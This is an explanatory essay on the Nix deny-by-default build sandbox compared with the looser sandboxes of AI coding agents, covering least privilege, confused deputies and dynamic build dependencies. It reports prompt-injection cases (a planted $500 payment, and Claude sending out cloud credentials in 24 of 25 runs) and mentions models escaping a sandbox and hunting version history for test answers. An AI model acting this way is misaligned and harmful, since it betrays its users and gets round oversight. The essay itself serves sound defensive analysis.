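# Deny-by-default build sandboxes and open-ended tool access for AI agents

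## Build steps, AI agents and the principle of least privilege

A sandbox limits which files a running program can read or change and which other computers it can contact. In a deny-by-default sandbox, the program starts with no access, and someone has to permit each file or connection it uses. Nix, a package manager (software that builds and installs other software), runs its builds this way. A build step can read only the inputs its recipe declares and can leave results only at output paths fixed beforehand. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, often run in sandboxes too, but usually in much looser ones, mostly because of the kind of work they do.

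For example, a small program that counts the words in a text file might consist of two C source files and a header, with a folder of tests. One job is to compile it, which means running the compiler, a fixed program that turns the source files into an executable. The other job starts when a user notices that the count is off by one for some files and asks an agent to find and fix the bug.

| | Compiling the word counter | Finding and fixing a bug in it |
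|---|---|---|
| Reads | Three source files, the compiler, the C standard library | The tests, their error output and whichever source files the error points to; perhaps the version history, a settings file or the code of an installed library |
| Writes | One executable | Edits to one or more source files, plus whatever the tests leave behind |
| Contacts | Nothing | The server that runs the model; perhaps a package registry or a documentation site |
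| List complete | Before the start | At the end |

Whoever writes the build recipe can fill in the left column before anything runs, but the right column can be filled in only as the work goes on. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes what the agent would likely do when asked to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Which files are relevant depends on the error output, which nobody has when the user types the request.

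Each of those steps is a tool call. The model requests to read a file or run a command, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then uses that result to choose its next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop, in which a user states a task in ordinary language and a model completes it by calling tools repeatedly.

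An agent's workspace is the directory in which it works, usually a project folder, but the workspace does not itself confine the agent. Anthropic tells its customers that, without a sandbox, an agent with a command-line tool can run any command its user could run. The agent can therefore reach the user's other projects and saved passwords. A compiler that the user starts from the same terminal has the same access. People have mostly accepted this because a compiler does not treat a comment in the source code as a new instruction, as an agent might.

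### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The idea that a program should have less access than the person who runs it is old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of these, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate if a privilege is misused.

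Their principle of fail-safe defaults covers the cases that nobody has thought about. Designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that access is denied where no rule exists. This is deny by default, and the list of permitted things is an allowlist. This approach makes mistakes easier to notice. If somebody writes an allowlist for the word counter and forgets the standard library, the compile fails at once and they add the missing line. If the sandbox instead permits everything except a list of forbidden files, and somebody forgets to forbid the folder of private keys, the compile still succeeds and the gap stays open until it is exploited.

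This reasoning is strongest for a fixed program. An agent that is refused permission can read the error message and try another way, and the user may see only a finished task, perhaps done a little worse. Some wrong refusals will therefore also go unnoticed.

Saltzer and Schroeder also described a difficulty that agents make worse. They wrote that designing a system around fixed permissions is relatively easy, but that much complexity arises once permissions have to change during use and running programs request the changes. A phone app is still close to the easy case. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions before installation and an analyst can check that list against the code. An agent has no such code to check. For an agent, "the job" in the 1975 definition is a sentence the user has just typed, and the user's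 next sentence may change it.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Even under least privilege, a program can misuse access that it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX, and staff had given the compiler permission to write there so that it could record statistics about its own use. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

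Hardy's confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart. The compiler had authority from Tymshare to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already holding one. A sandbox like Nix's is a blunter remedy, since the billing file would not be present in the sandbox for the compiler to open.

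An AI agent carries its user's authority over files and accounts while it reads text by strangers, such as web pages, bug reports and package documentation. Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), expects agents to multiply confusable deputies, programs that can be tricked into misusing their authority, "at superhuman rates". The usual way to trick an agent is prompt injection, in which text in the material it reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and the results include an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. If the agent's task includes buying the ticket, it needs the power to pay, so removing its unneeded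 privileges would still leave it able to make the payment.

A designer also cannot simply forbid agents to act on anything they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design, since the agent has to learn from it how to use the tool. They also describe an agent that sets out to summarise one bug report, discovers that the report depends on another and decides to summarise both, which is probably what the user wanted. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing even the source of new text.

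### The operating-system devices

Nix builds and coding agents on Linux run inside much the same machinery.

A namespace gives a group of processes (running programs) their own isolated instance of a resource that the rest of the machine shares. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including ones for mounted file systems, network devices, process IDs and user IDs.

A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a chosen place in the file tree, optionally as read-only. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool for building sandboxes, starts with an empty file tree and adds only what its command line specifies. For example, the option `--ro-bind /usr /usr` makes the machine's installed programs visible but read-only. A home directory that the command line leaves out does not exist inside the sandbox.

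A system-call filter restricts which requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel document *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that such filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the part of the kernel that a hostile program can attack, but controlling information requires other mechanisms.

A filtering network proxy is a program outside the sandbox that relays connections from inside it after checking each requested host name against a list. Anthropic's Linux sandbox for Claude Code runs shell commands in a network namespace with no connection of its own, so they can reach the network only through the proxy.

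Nix starts each Linux build in new mount, network and process namespaces and bind-mounts the declared inputs read-only, according to *the build sandbox*, a short description of the system. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox uses Bubblewrap, which relies on many of the same mechanisms. Bubblewrap's documentation states that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it, and an agent's sandbox is looser than a build's because someone chose settings that permit more.

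### Sources of harm

The build sandbox mainly guards against accidents. MyNixOS's *nix.settings.sandbox* describes the sandbox's purpose as preventing impurities, meaning dependence on things outside Nix's store of inputs. A compile that silently picks up a library from one developer's machine may fail or behave differently on another. Agents can also cause accidents, for example by misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder.

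With agents, harm can come from more sources. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. A careless user may have the agent run a destructive command without understanding it, and a malicious one may ask for the damage outright. A model misbehaves when it takes a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company finds that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions that nobody thought to write down. This supports fail-safe defaults, since a list of forbidden actions covers only those its author thought of. Outside attackers can plant instructions in a README, the introductory file of a software project. A tool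 that fetches the file can pass every malware check and still deliver the instructions to the model.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether harm comes from an attacker, a careless user or a badly behaved model. During an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary shared work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concluded that only limits around the agent would have stopped this, namely a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and a network rule that blocked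 the upload.

A sandbox therefore works even when no one knows why an agent misbehaved. Training the model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reports that in a test of prompt injection, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If a credentials file is never put in the sandbox, an agent running there can't leak it, however many times an attacker tries.

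### False denial and excess authority

Let *N* be the set of accesses a task needs and *G* the set the sandbox grants. Exact least privilege means *G* = *N*. A sandbox can depart from this by refusing an access in *N*, which is a false denial, or by granting one outside *N*, which is excess authority.

For the compile, the recipe's author can write down *N* and grant exactly that. For the bug fix, suppose the user grants the agent only the three source files and the tests. If the fault lies in an installed library, the agent meets a false denial and may patch the symptom in the wrong place. If the user instead grants the whole home directory, the agent can make the repair, but it can also read the user's private keys. *N* is also hard to define for the bug fix because there may be several sound repairs, each needing different files.

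Either error is easy to eliminate alone. Granting everything eliminates false denials. Zhang and colleagues cite Robert Morris's rules for computer security as the opposite policy, which forb

ids owning a computer, turning it on or using it. Tymshare spent years with rules between these extremes. Hardy recalls that every clause letting programs open files in a new kind of case created security problems in programs that had been secure, and every added restriction broke legitimate programs. The last version of the rule he wrote down needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

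Enough false denials can also lead to unlimited access, because people tend to switch off a mechanism that gets in their way. Excess authority is harder to measure than false denials. Zhang and colleagues score their design by how many tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack under way, and by how often attacks succeed. False denials lower the completion scores, but excess authority shows up only if one of the test attacks exploits it, so an agent that could have read the private keys but never did loses no points for having that access. Counting surplus permissions would not be enough either, because needless access to a public README does no harm, while needless access to a bank account could do a great deal. Anthropic therefore thinks in terms of "blast radius", the amount of damage a failure could do.

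Nix can keep both excess authority and false denials close to zero because someone declares the inputs of every build step before it runs. For an agent, the question is how much excess authority the same deny-by-default rule can remove before false denials block useful work.

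## How the Nix build sandbox limits reads and writes

A Nix build recipe, called a *derivation*, describes one build step, in which a fixed program runs once to turn given input files into output files. Most developers generate derivations with helper code that fills in the usual tools and settings. In *How do Nix builds work*, Evans (2023) avoided most of these helpers and wrote a derivation almost from scratch for paperjam, a small program that uses the PDF library qpdf.

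The finished derivation has a name, a system type (here, a Mac with an Apple processor), a builder, environment variables, one output and a list of inputs. The builder is the program that Nix runs. For paperjam, it is a shell script with three commands that unpack the source code, enter its folder, and compile and install the program. The inputs are that script and the results of 13 other derivations, including the compiler, qpdf, the unpacking tool `tar` and the source code.

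Whoever creates the derivation must list every input in one explicit field, according to nix.dev's *Store Derivation and Deriving Path*, a chapter of the official manual. Nix does not work out the inputs by searching the other fields, although most of them also appear there, for example in the environment variable that tells the compiler where to find qpdf. The Nix language does most of the listing. When a developer writes `${pkgs.qpdf}` in a recipe, Nix inserts qpdf's location into the text and adds qpdf to the inputs. If the developer pastes in the same location as ordinary text, Nix does not add qpdf to the inputs, and it is missing when the build runs.

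All these locations are in the Nix store, a directory that is normally `/nix/store`. It holds every input and every finished output under a name that starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data change. Nix builds or downloads all the inputs of a step before it starts the step, so paperjam's script runs only when the whole list is in the store. (An experimental feature, dynamic derivations, lets one step write the recipe for a later one.)

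### The output path

A derivation also fixes where the result must go. For paperjam this is a single path in the store, and Nix computes it before the compiler has produced anything. nix.dev's *Input-addressing derivation outputs* gives the method. For a derivation *d*, Nix calculates

*H*(*d*) = SHA-256(the text of *d*, with each input derivation *e* replaced by *H*(*e*)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Nix leaves the output path out of the text at this stage, since the path depends on the answer. It then derives the path from *H*(*d*), the name of the package and the name of the output.

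Because Nix treats each input's recipe in the same way, *H*(*d*) depends on the entire chain of recipes beneath *d*. If someone changes a compiler option in the recipe for qpdf, *H*(qpdf) changes, which changes *H*(paperjam). Nix then gives paperjam a new output path and rebuilds it, even though paperjam's own recipe is the same. This happens even if the new program is byte-for-byte identical to the old one, because the path depends on how Nix built the program, not on its contents.

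In return, Nix can check whether a result already exists before building it. If the store has something at the output path, Nix uses it. Otherwise, Nix can query a binary cache, a server that holds ready-made results under the same paths. A user cannot verify a download by hashing it and comparing the hash with the path, because the path is not a hash of the contents. By default, Nix therefore accepts a download only if it has a signature from a trusted key, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual page for Nix's settings.

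A derivation may have several outputs. Evans also printed the derivation for jq, a tool for processing data files. It has six outputs: programs, libraries, files for developers, documentation, manual pages and a default output named `out`. Debian's *derivations.md* shows that Nix adds the output's name to the end of the path, as in `example-doc`, except for `out`, which gets no suffix. Other recipes can then request one output without the rest. For example, jq's recipe requests only the developer files of the oniguruma library. A recipe names all its outputs before the build starts.

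### Inside the sandbox

Nix turns its sandbox on by default on Linux but not on macOS, which Evans was using. nix.dev's *Building* specifies the environment in which a builder starts.

| The builder needs | Nix provides |
|---|---|
| A home directory | `/homeless-shelter`, which does not exist |
| A search path for commands such as `tar` | `/path-not-set`, unless the recipe supplies a real one |
| A working directory, also for temporary files | `/build`, new and almost empty |
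| Other environment variables | Those in the recipe, and none from the user's own session |
| Files in the store | The declared inputs and whatever they refer to |
| A place for the result | The output path, where nothing exists yet |
| A network | A loopback connection, over which programs in the sandbox can reach only one another |

The two odd names in the table are paths that don't exist, which prevents programs from falling back on defaults. If the search path were unset, a shell would use a list of standard directories compiled into it. If the home directory were unset, a program might look it up in the system's list of accounts and then read the user's personal settings from it.

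The declared inputs alone would not be enough, because qpdf needs other libraries to run. Nix therefore provides the closure of the inputs, which is the inputs and everything they refer to, directly or indirectly. This creates a little excess authority, because the paperjam build can read a library that its author never listed, only because qpdf refers to it, and might depend on it by accident. The harm is limited, since the library's recipe is already part of the calculation of *H*(paperjam) and any change to the recipe gives paperjam a new output path.

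An exact list can also become very long. On macOS, Nix has to pass the permitted paths to Apple's sandbox as a set of rules. A bug report on Apple's developer forum, *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, describes builds with so many dependencies that the rules broke the sandbox. In one case, the rules had a length of 66,460, over the maximum of 65,535. Developers worked around that limit, but the report is about a second crash with the same cause.

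A builder can write files only to its temporary directory and its output paths, and only the output paths are kept after the build. It runs under a dedicated user account. nix.dev's *nix.conf* explains that if builds ran under the account of the person who requested them, that person could interfere with the result during the build. Nix also never runs two builds under the same account at the same time, because one could alter the other's output. On Linux, a builder cannot gain extra privileges through programs such as `sudo`.

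Nix can run builds without the sandbox, but they can then read the rest of the store. The manual discourages this but adds that it works less badly than people might expect. Every name in the store contains a hash, so a well-behaved program is unlikely to find a package whose name it wasn't given, although a malicious program could list the directory.

### After the builder exits

When the builder exits without an error, Nix checks that every output path exists. Nix does the remaining work after the builder has stopped or Nix has killed it, so the files Nix examines can no longer change.

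Nix first removes traces of who made the files and when. According to nix.dev's *Building*, another edition of the same manual chapter, Nix sets every file's modification time to one second past midnight on 1 January 1970 and makes every file read-only, while keeping executable files executable. It also clears the permission bits that would let a program run with its owner's privileges instead of those of the user running it.

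Nix then scans the output for references by searching each file for the hash of every input. If the finished paperjam program contains the hash from qpdf's path, it probably loads qpdf when it runs, so Nix records that paperjam refers to qpdf. If the compiler's hash appears nowhere, a user can install paperjam without the compiler. Nobody has to declare these run-time dependencies. The scan works because the builder had access only to its inputs, so Nix has a finite list of hashes to look for. The scan would miss a path that the builder had compressed or scrambled.

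A recipe can also set conditions that the output must meet. nix.dev's *Advanced Attributes* gives an example in which the output must not refer to the C compiler and, together with everything it refers to, must not exceed 256 MiB. Developers use such checks to catch accidental dependencies. The checks cover only the output's size and references, so a harmful program could pass them all.

Finally, Nix registers the output in its database as a valid member of the store and deletes the temporary directory. Developers can tell Nix to keep the directory if a build fails so they can look for the cause.

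### Undeclared reads and writes

Evans started with a recipe that declared little more than the source code, ran it, and fixed nine errors, one after another, until it worked. First the shell could not find `tar`, then the compiler was missing, and then a header file from qpdf was missing. Each time, Evans found the Nix package that contained the missing item and added it to the recipe.

Because a Mac build normally runs without the sandbox, the emptied environment probably caused most of these errors by itself. The search path didn't point to a real directory, and Nix's version of the compiler looked for libraries only where the recipe specified. On Linux, the sandbox would also have withheld the files themselves. Either way, the error was usually "No such file or directory", which doesn't show whether Nix withheld the file or the machine never had it.

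The ninth error occurred because Paperjam's installation script tried to write the program to `/usr/local/bin`, the traditional place for software that a user adds to the system. Evans changed one line so that the script used the output path instead.

The official nix.dev tutorial, *Packaging existing software with Nix*, teaches the same routine with icat, a program that displays pictures in a terminal. The first build fails because `Imlib2.h` is missing. The developer searches the package collection for imlib2, adds it to the inputs and tries again. The compiler gets a little further, then stops because `X11/Xlib.h` is missing. The tutorial spends several paragraphs on finding the right package for this file, since a search for "x11" returns too many results.

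These are false denials, and a person has to resolve each one because the sandbox cannot distinguish a forgotten library from one that the build should not have. Developers put up with this work because they do it once for each recipe. After that, anyone can build icat without seeing the errors again, until a new version needs something else.

The web page *the build sandbox* claims that violations fail immediately, with an error that points directly at what is missing. That is often true, but Evans's fifth error was less helpful. It came from the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, and concerned a symbol called `_iconv`. Adding the iconv library's location to the recipe did not help. Evans went "around in circles" before comparing the settings with those of an earlier, working build and finding that the linker also needed an explicit instruction to use the library. Paperjam's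 developers had probably assumed Linux, where the standard C library includes the iconv functions.

Some undeclared reads produce no error. A program may look for an optional file, fail to find it and continue differently. The build then succeeds, so the developer has no reason to look at the recipe again.

### The purpose of the sandbox

According to the manual, the build process aims mainly to be deterministic so that results can be cached. Suppose a package built correctly last year using an undeclared file that has since disappeared. Nobody notices, because the result is still cached. Then a developer makes a small change to the recipe, Nix has to rebuild the package, and the build fails for a reason unrelated to the change. If the sandbox had blocked the undeclared file, the developer would have found the problem last year and declared the file.

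The sandbox makes repeatable results more likely but cannot ensure them. The nix.dev glossary defines purity as the assumption that equal derivations always produce the same output, but says this "cannot be guaranteed in general". For example, a builder can still read the clock and write the date into its output.

Protection against hostile code is a separate matter, and the maintainers of these systems differ on how much of it to promise. nix.dev's *Security* states that when several people share a machine, none of them can substitute a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, for a package that another person uses. This protection comes mainly from file ownership. According to nix.dev's chapter on multi-user installations, a privileged account owns the store, and ordinary users have to send their requests to the Nix daemon, a background service that builds packages for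 them.

Lix is an independently maintained variant of Nix whose developers promise less security from the sandbox. Lix's *Multi-User Mode* describes the sandbox as primarily a way to prevent reproducibility mistakes and says that multi-user mode is not a strong boundary between users. It advises against building untrusted code on any machine where that boundary matters. A security notice from Lix (2026) repeats that the Lix daemon is not a security boundary. Nix has also had security flaws, including one in 2026 that, according to the *Nix security advisory*, let ordinary users overwrite files with full administrator rights.

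The sandbox limits what a build step can read, but not who else can read the step's inputs and outputs. A private key in a user's home directory is safe from an ordinary sandboxed build because the sandbox doesn't include the home directory. But if a developer declares a password as a build input, Nix copies it into the store, and nix.dev's *Secrets* warns that every user on the system can read the store. The password may also end up in an external cache. The manual advises keeping secrets out of builds and having the finished program read them from a protected file when it runs.

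### Fixed-output derivations

Source code usually comes from the internet, so Nix lets one kind of build step, the fixed-output derivation, use the network. Its author states the hash of the result in advance, and the build fails if the result does not match.

One of paperjam's 13 input derivations downloads its source code this way, as an archive from the author's website. Evans's recipe contains the address and the expected hash. The step that compiles paperjam doesn't use the network, because the archive is already a file in the store.

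nix.dev's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* calls this arrangement "carefully controlled impurity". Whatever the downloading program does while it runs, it can affect later steps only through its output, and the hash has already determined what that output must be. The address no longer matters either. If a website moves, the developer changes the address and leaves the hash alone. Nix ignores the address when it calculates output paths, so nothing needs rebuilding. Otherwise, a new address for the source code of the standard C library would force Linux users to rebuild almost every package they have.

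In the icat tutorial's simpler first example, GNU Hello, the developer leaves the hash blank, lets the build fail and copies the hash from the error message. This is convenient, but the hash then shows only that the file has not changed since that first download. If an attacker had already replaced the file, the developer would copy the hash of the attacker's version.

The hash also restricts only what comes in. A downloading step could send its inputs to any server it can reach, and the build would still succeed as long as the right file appeared at the end. Such steps use the machine's own network connection, so they may be able to reach services on the local network. Unlike ordinary steps, they can also receive selected environment variables from outside the sandbox. Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix recipes, uses this to pass on proxy settings. The risk is modest because a downloading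 step normally has few inputs and nothing private among them.

When a download fails its hash check, current versions of Nix keep the file in the store as a valid object but do not register it as the derivation's output, so no later step receives it through that derivation. If the developer wrote the wrong hash and corrects it, Nix does not have to download the file again.

### Extra paths and unsandboxed builds

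The author of a recipe decides whether to use a fixed-output derivation, but other exceptions are up to the person who runs the machine. The setting `sandbox-paths` lists files and directories that Nix adds to the sandbox for every build, even if the recipe doesn't mention them. For example, an administrator can add the device file for a graphics card, with a question mark after the name so that builds still work on machines without one. If an added path is in the store, Nix also adds everything it refers to. An administrator can also have Nix run a program before each build that receives the derivation and can specify extra paths for that build alone.

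By default, Nix usually adds one extra path to the sandbox, `/bin/sh`, because many scripts expect to find a shell there.

To exempt a single package from the sandbox, the recipe's author has to add the attribute `__noChroot`, and the machine's administrator, who may be the same person, has to set `sandbox` to `relaxed` instead of `true`. If the setting is `true`, a recipe with that attribute fails to build. MyNixOS describes the relaxed mode as a "quick hack" and urges caution. According to Arch Linux's manual page, relaxed mode also runs fixed-output derivations, the steps that download files, outside the sandbox. An administrator who relaxes the setting for one package therefore gives every download step access to any file that its build account can read, and a network connection to send it over.

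The same page also lists a setting, on by default, that turns sandboxing off when the Linux kernel does not allow it, so a build can run without a sandbox even if the user never chose that. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. It suits a tool meant for repeatable builds, since a user whose machine cannot provide a sandbox may still want the software, but it would be a poor choice for a sandbox that had to contain an attacker.

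The attribute `__noChroot` is part of the derivation, so anyone who reads the recipe can see it, and adding it changes the output path. The `sandbox` option is a machine setting, and according to MyNixOS, changing it does not affect derivation hashes and so does not trigger a rebuild. A package therefore has the same path whether Nix built it with no sandbox or under the strictest setting.

### The settings as a hidden input

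Zakaria's *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input* (July 2026) shows a possible consequence of this with a very small derivation that declares no inputs. Its builder is a shell that looks for a file named `/truth`. If the file exists, the shell reads a number from it. Otherwise, it uses 4. It then writes "2 + 2 =" and the number to the output path.

Zakaria built this once with the normal settings. The sandbox had no `/truth`, so the answer was 4. Zakaria then put the number 5 in a file, deleted the first result so that Nix would not reuse it, and built the same derivation again with one extra option, which mounted the file in the sandbox as `/truth`.

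| | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | `xbik44…-answer.drv` | `xbik44…-answer.drv` |
| `/truth` in the sandbox | Absent | Contains 5 |
| Output path | `qba6…-answer` | `qba6…-answer` |
| Contents of the output | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 5 |

The output path depends only on the derivation, but the contents depend on both the derivation and the sandbox's settings. Nix has a command that repeats a build and compares the results, but it may not reveal the dependence on the settings, because the build returns 5 every time on a machine where `/truth` is always mounted.

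The derivation also depends on the settings for its builder, `/bin/sh`. It declares no inputs, so the shell is available only because the default `sandbox-paths` setting includes it. Whoever compiles Nix sets that default, so two people with the same version can have different shells, or one of them can have none. The manual describes the default shell as bash, but Zakaria found that the copy of Nix in Nixpkgs comes with busybox, a smaller shell.

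Zakaria had found the problem while building OpenJDK, a free version of the Java development tools, with recipes from Guix. Guix is a package manager that branched off from Nix, and its sandbox provides no `/bin/sh`. One of the build's scripts needs that shell. Under Guix the script fails, but the build continues and produces a working Java. Under Nix the script ran, the build silently took a different path, and the resulting Java was broken. Excess authority caused this damage without an attacker, because the build could read a file whose absence the recipe had come to depend on.

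By then Zakaria had uploaded the broken version to a binary cache. Correcting the settings did not change the derivation or its output path, so Nix kept fetching the broken copy from the cache instead of building a new one.

An obvious fix would be to include the settings in the hash. Zakaria argues that this would make Nix unusable, because two machines with slightly different versions of busybox would compute different output paths for every package and could no longer share a cache. A reply in the forum discussion of the post, also titled *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input*, disagrees, arguing that recipes already depend on many packages whose versions vary, and that developers handle this by pinning, or recording the exact version to use. The reply seems right about the shell, which could become a declared input like any other. Pinning helps less with something like a graphics card's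 device file, which belongs to a particular machine and has no version to pin.

The example gives attackers little that they lacked before. Only trusted users can change `sandbox-paths`, and Arch Linux's manual page equates that status with full control of the machine. Someone with a trusted signing key could put a false package in a cache more directly. Zakaria complains that it happened by accident and that nothing in the derivation showed it.

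A sandbox's settings are thus an input to everything that runs inside it, even when the sandbox exists to keep undeclared inputs out. Repeating a build exactly, or finding out afterwards what it could have read, requires a record of both the settings and the derivation.

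## How build systems handle inputs discovered during a build

Evans could eventually list everything paperjam needs, because the list stays the same from one build to the next. But some build steps have to read one input before anyone can tell what the next one is. The word counter is a mild case, because someone has to read the include lines in its C files to know which header the compiler will open.

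### Static and dynamic dependencies

*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) describes build tools as different as Make and Excel in one framework. A static dependency is an input the build system can know before a step runs, while a dynamic dependency becomes known only from the contents of other inputs.

Make uses static dependencies. A makefile lists each file with the files it depends on. Make orders the files so that each comes after its dependencies, then starts building. It can report a missing file or a circular dependency before it builds anything.

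Excel can't always determine which cells a formula needs before it starts calculating. Suppose a spreadsheet has 10 in cell A1, 20 in A2 and 1 in C1, and B1 contains the formula `INDIRECT("A" & C1)`. The formula joins the letter A to the value of C1 to get "A1", then returns the value of that cell, so B1 shows 10. If the user changes C1 to 2, the same formula reads A2 instead, and B1 shows 20. If C1 held the result of a long calculation, Excel couldn't determine which cell B1 needs until that calculation had finished.

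If a sandbox let B1 read only the cells named in its formula, it would permit C1 and refuse A1, a false denial. If it permitted all of column A, the formula would work, but B1 would have excess authority over every cell in the column that it didn't read. Excel makes a similar compromise in recalculation. The cells `INDIRECT` will read can't be determined from the formula alone, so Excel recalculates B1 even when the only change is to a cell B1 doesn't use.

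The formula `IF(C1=1,B2,A2)` is easier because it names every cell it might read. A list of those three cells covers every case, although either B2 or A2 always goes unread. But listing possible inputs can make cells appear to depend on each other when they don't. Mokhov and colleagues give an example in which B1 contains this formula and B2 contains `IF(C1=1,A1,B1)`. Each cell mentions the other, so Make would find a circular dependency and be unable to order them. Excel can calculate both, because for any value of C1 only one of them reads the other.

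Their software example uses Shake, a build tool that Mitchell designed. A project publishes its files in an archive, `release.tar`. The file `release.txt` lists what goes into the archive. Shake creates `release.txt` by joining `bins.txt`, which lists programs, and `docs.txt`, which lists documentation. Before the first build, `release.txt` may not exist.

| The rule for `release.tar` | Shake's response | Inputs known so far |
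|---|---|---|
| Requests `release.txt` | Builds it from the two shorter lists | `release.txt` |
| Reads the names in it | None | `release.txt` |
| Requests every file named | Builds any that are missing or out of date | `release.txt` and all the files it names |
| Runs the archiving program `tar` on them | Stores the list of inputs for next time | The same |

If a developer writes a README and adds its name to `docs.txt`, Shake rebuilds `release.txt`, and the rule reads the new name and requests the file. Nobody has to edit the rule. Shake also records the new dependency, so it rebuilds the archive if only the README changes later.

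### Applicative and monadic tasks

Mokhov and colleagues call these two kinds of task applicative and monadic, after concepts in Haskell, the language they use for their models. An applicative task has a fixed set of requests and only combines the answers. In a monadic task, the answer to one request can determine the next request. Adding A1 and A2 is applicative, while `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` is monadic.

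In their model, a task is a function that receives another function, `fetch`, as its argument. The task gives `fetch` the name of an input and gets back its value. The type of a task is

Task *c* *k* *v* = (*k* → *f* *v*) → *f* *v*, for every *f* that satisfies *c*.

Here *k* is the type of names, such as cell names or file names, and *v* is the type of values. The part in brackets is `fetch`, and the final *f* *v* is the task's own result. The letter *f* stands for whatever the build system does around a value, such as building it first or making a note of it. The constraint *c* fixes how a task may combine its requests. An applicative task has the type Task Applicative *k* *v*, and a monadic one has the type Task Monad *k* *v*. The main operations that they allow are

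Applicative: *f* (*a* → *b*) → *f* *a* → *f* *b*

Monad: *f* *a* → (*a* → *f* *b*) → *f* *b*

The applicative operation combines the results of two computations that both exist before either runs. In the monadic operation, the second computation depends on *a*, the result of the first, so the build system can't determine what the second will request until the first has finished.

The difference also appears in pure mathematics. A program can tell from the number 5 alone that calculating the fifth Fibonacci number requires the fourth and the third. The Ackermann function has the rule *A*(*m*, *n*) = *A*(*m* − 1, *A*(*m*, *n* − 1)) when *m* and *n* are both above zero. To find *A*(1, 1), a program has to calculate *A*(1, 0), which is 2, before it knows that it also needs *A*(0, 2).

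A build system can list the inputs of an applicative task without doing the task's work, by running it with a dummy `fetch` that records each requested name and returns no value. For the sum of A1 and A2, this produces both names. For `INDIRECT("A" & C1)`, the dummy would record C1, but the task can't form the next name without C1's value. The build system has to run a monadic task like this one on real values and log each request as it occurs. Mokhov and colleagues do this with the `IF` formula in B1. When C1 is 1, the log contains C1 and B2, and when C1 is 2, it contains C1 and A2. An exact list of permitted inputs for such a task is therefore available only after the run it was supposed to restrict.

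Mitchell (2014) concludes in *Applicative vs Monadic build systems* that almost no build system is purely applicative, meaning limited to static dependencies. Mitchell points out that Make's ordinary rules are applicative, but that common versions of Make have two ways around this limit. A makefile can run a shell command and insert the output into its own text before Make reads the dependencies, and it can include further rules that the build itself has produced. Designers who assume a fixed list of inputs have generally had to add an exception later.

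### Restarting and suspending

When a running step requests an input that isn't ready, a restarting scheduler aborts the step, builds the input and runs the step again from the beginning. A suspending scheduler instead pauses the step, builds the input and then resumes the step.

Suppose a program is made from two compiled files, `main.o` and `util.o`, and the build system starts with the step that links them. With suspension, the system pauses that step to build `main.o`, resumes it, pauses it again to build `util.o`, and then finishes it. With restarts, the system abandons the step, builds both files, and runs the step again from the beginning, repeating any work the step had already done.

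When a cell needs a value that has not been calculated yet, Excel aborts the cell and restarts it later. It saves the order of calculation that worked last time, so most recalculations involve no aborted cells. Shake instead suspends a task until its input is ready, which avoids repeated work but keeps half-finished tasks in memory. Mokhov and colleagues consider suspension optimal in theory but add that the repeated work is often a small part of the total. Restarting is also safe only if the abandoned attempt did no harm, which is reasonable to assume for a calculation or a compile but not for a step that has already sent a message to someone.

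*Skyframe*, a guide to the engine inside Google's build tool Bazel, describes restarting in more detail. A function requests a value by calling `env.getValue`, which returns the value if it is ready and an empty answer, `null`, if it is not. If the function receives `null`, it has to stop and return `null` itself. Bazel then computes the missing value and calls the function again, and this time the request succeeds. For example, a function that reads a file may find a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another one. It requests the target, which may be another link, and so on until it reaches an ordinary file.

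### Import from derivation and dynamic derivations

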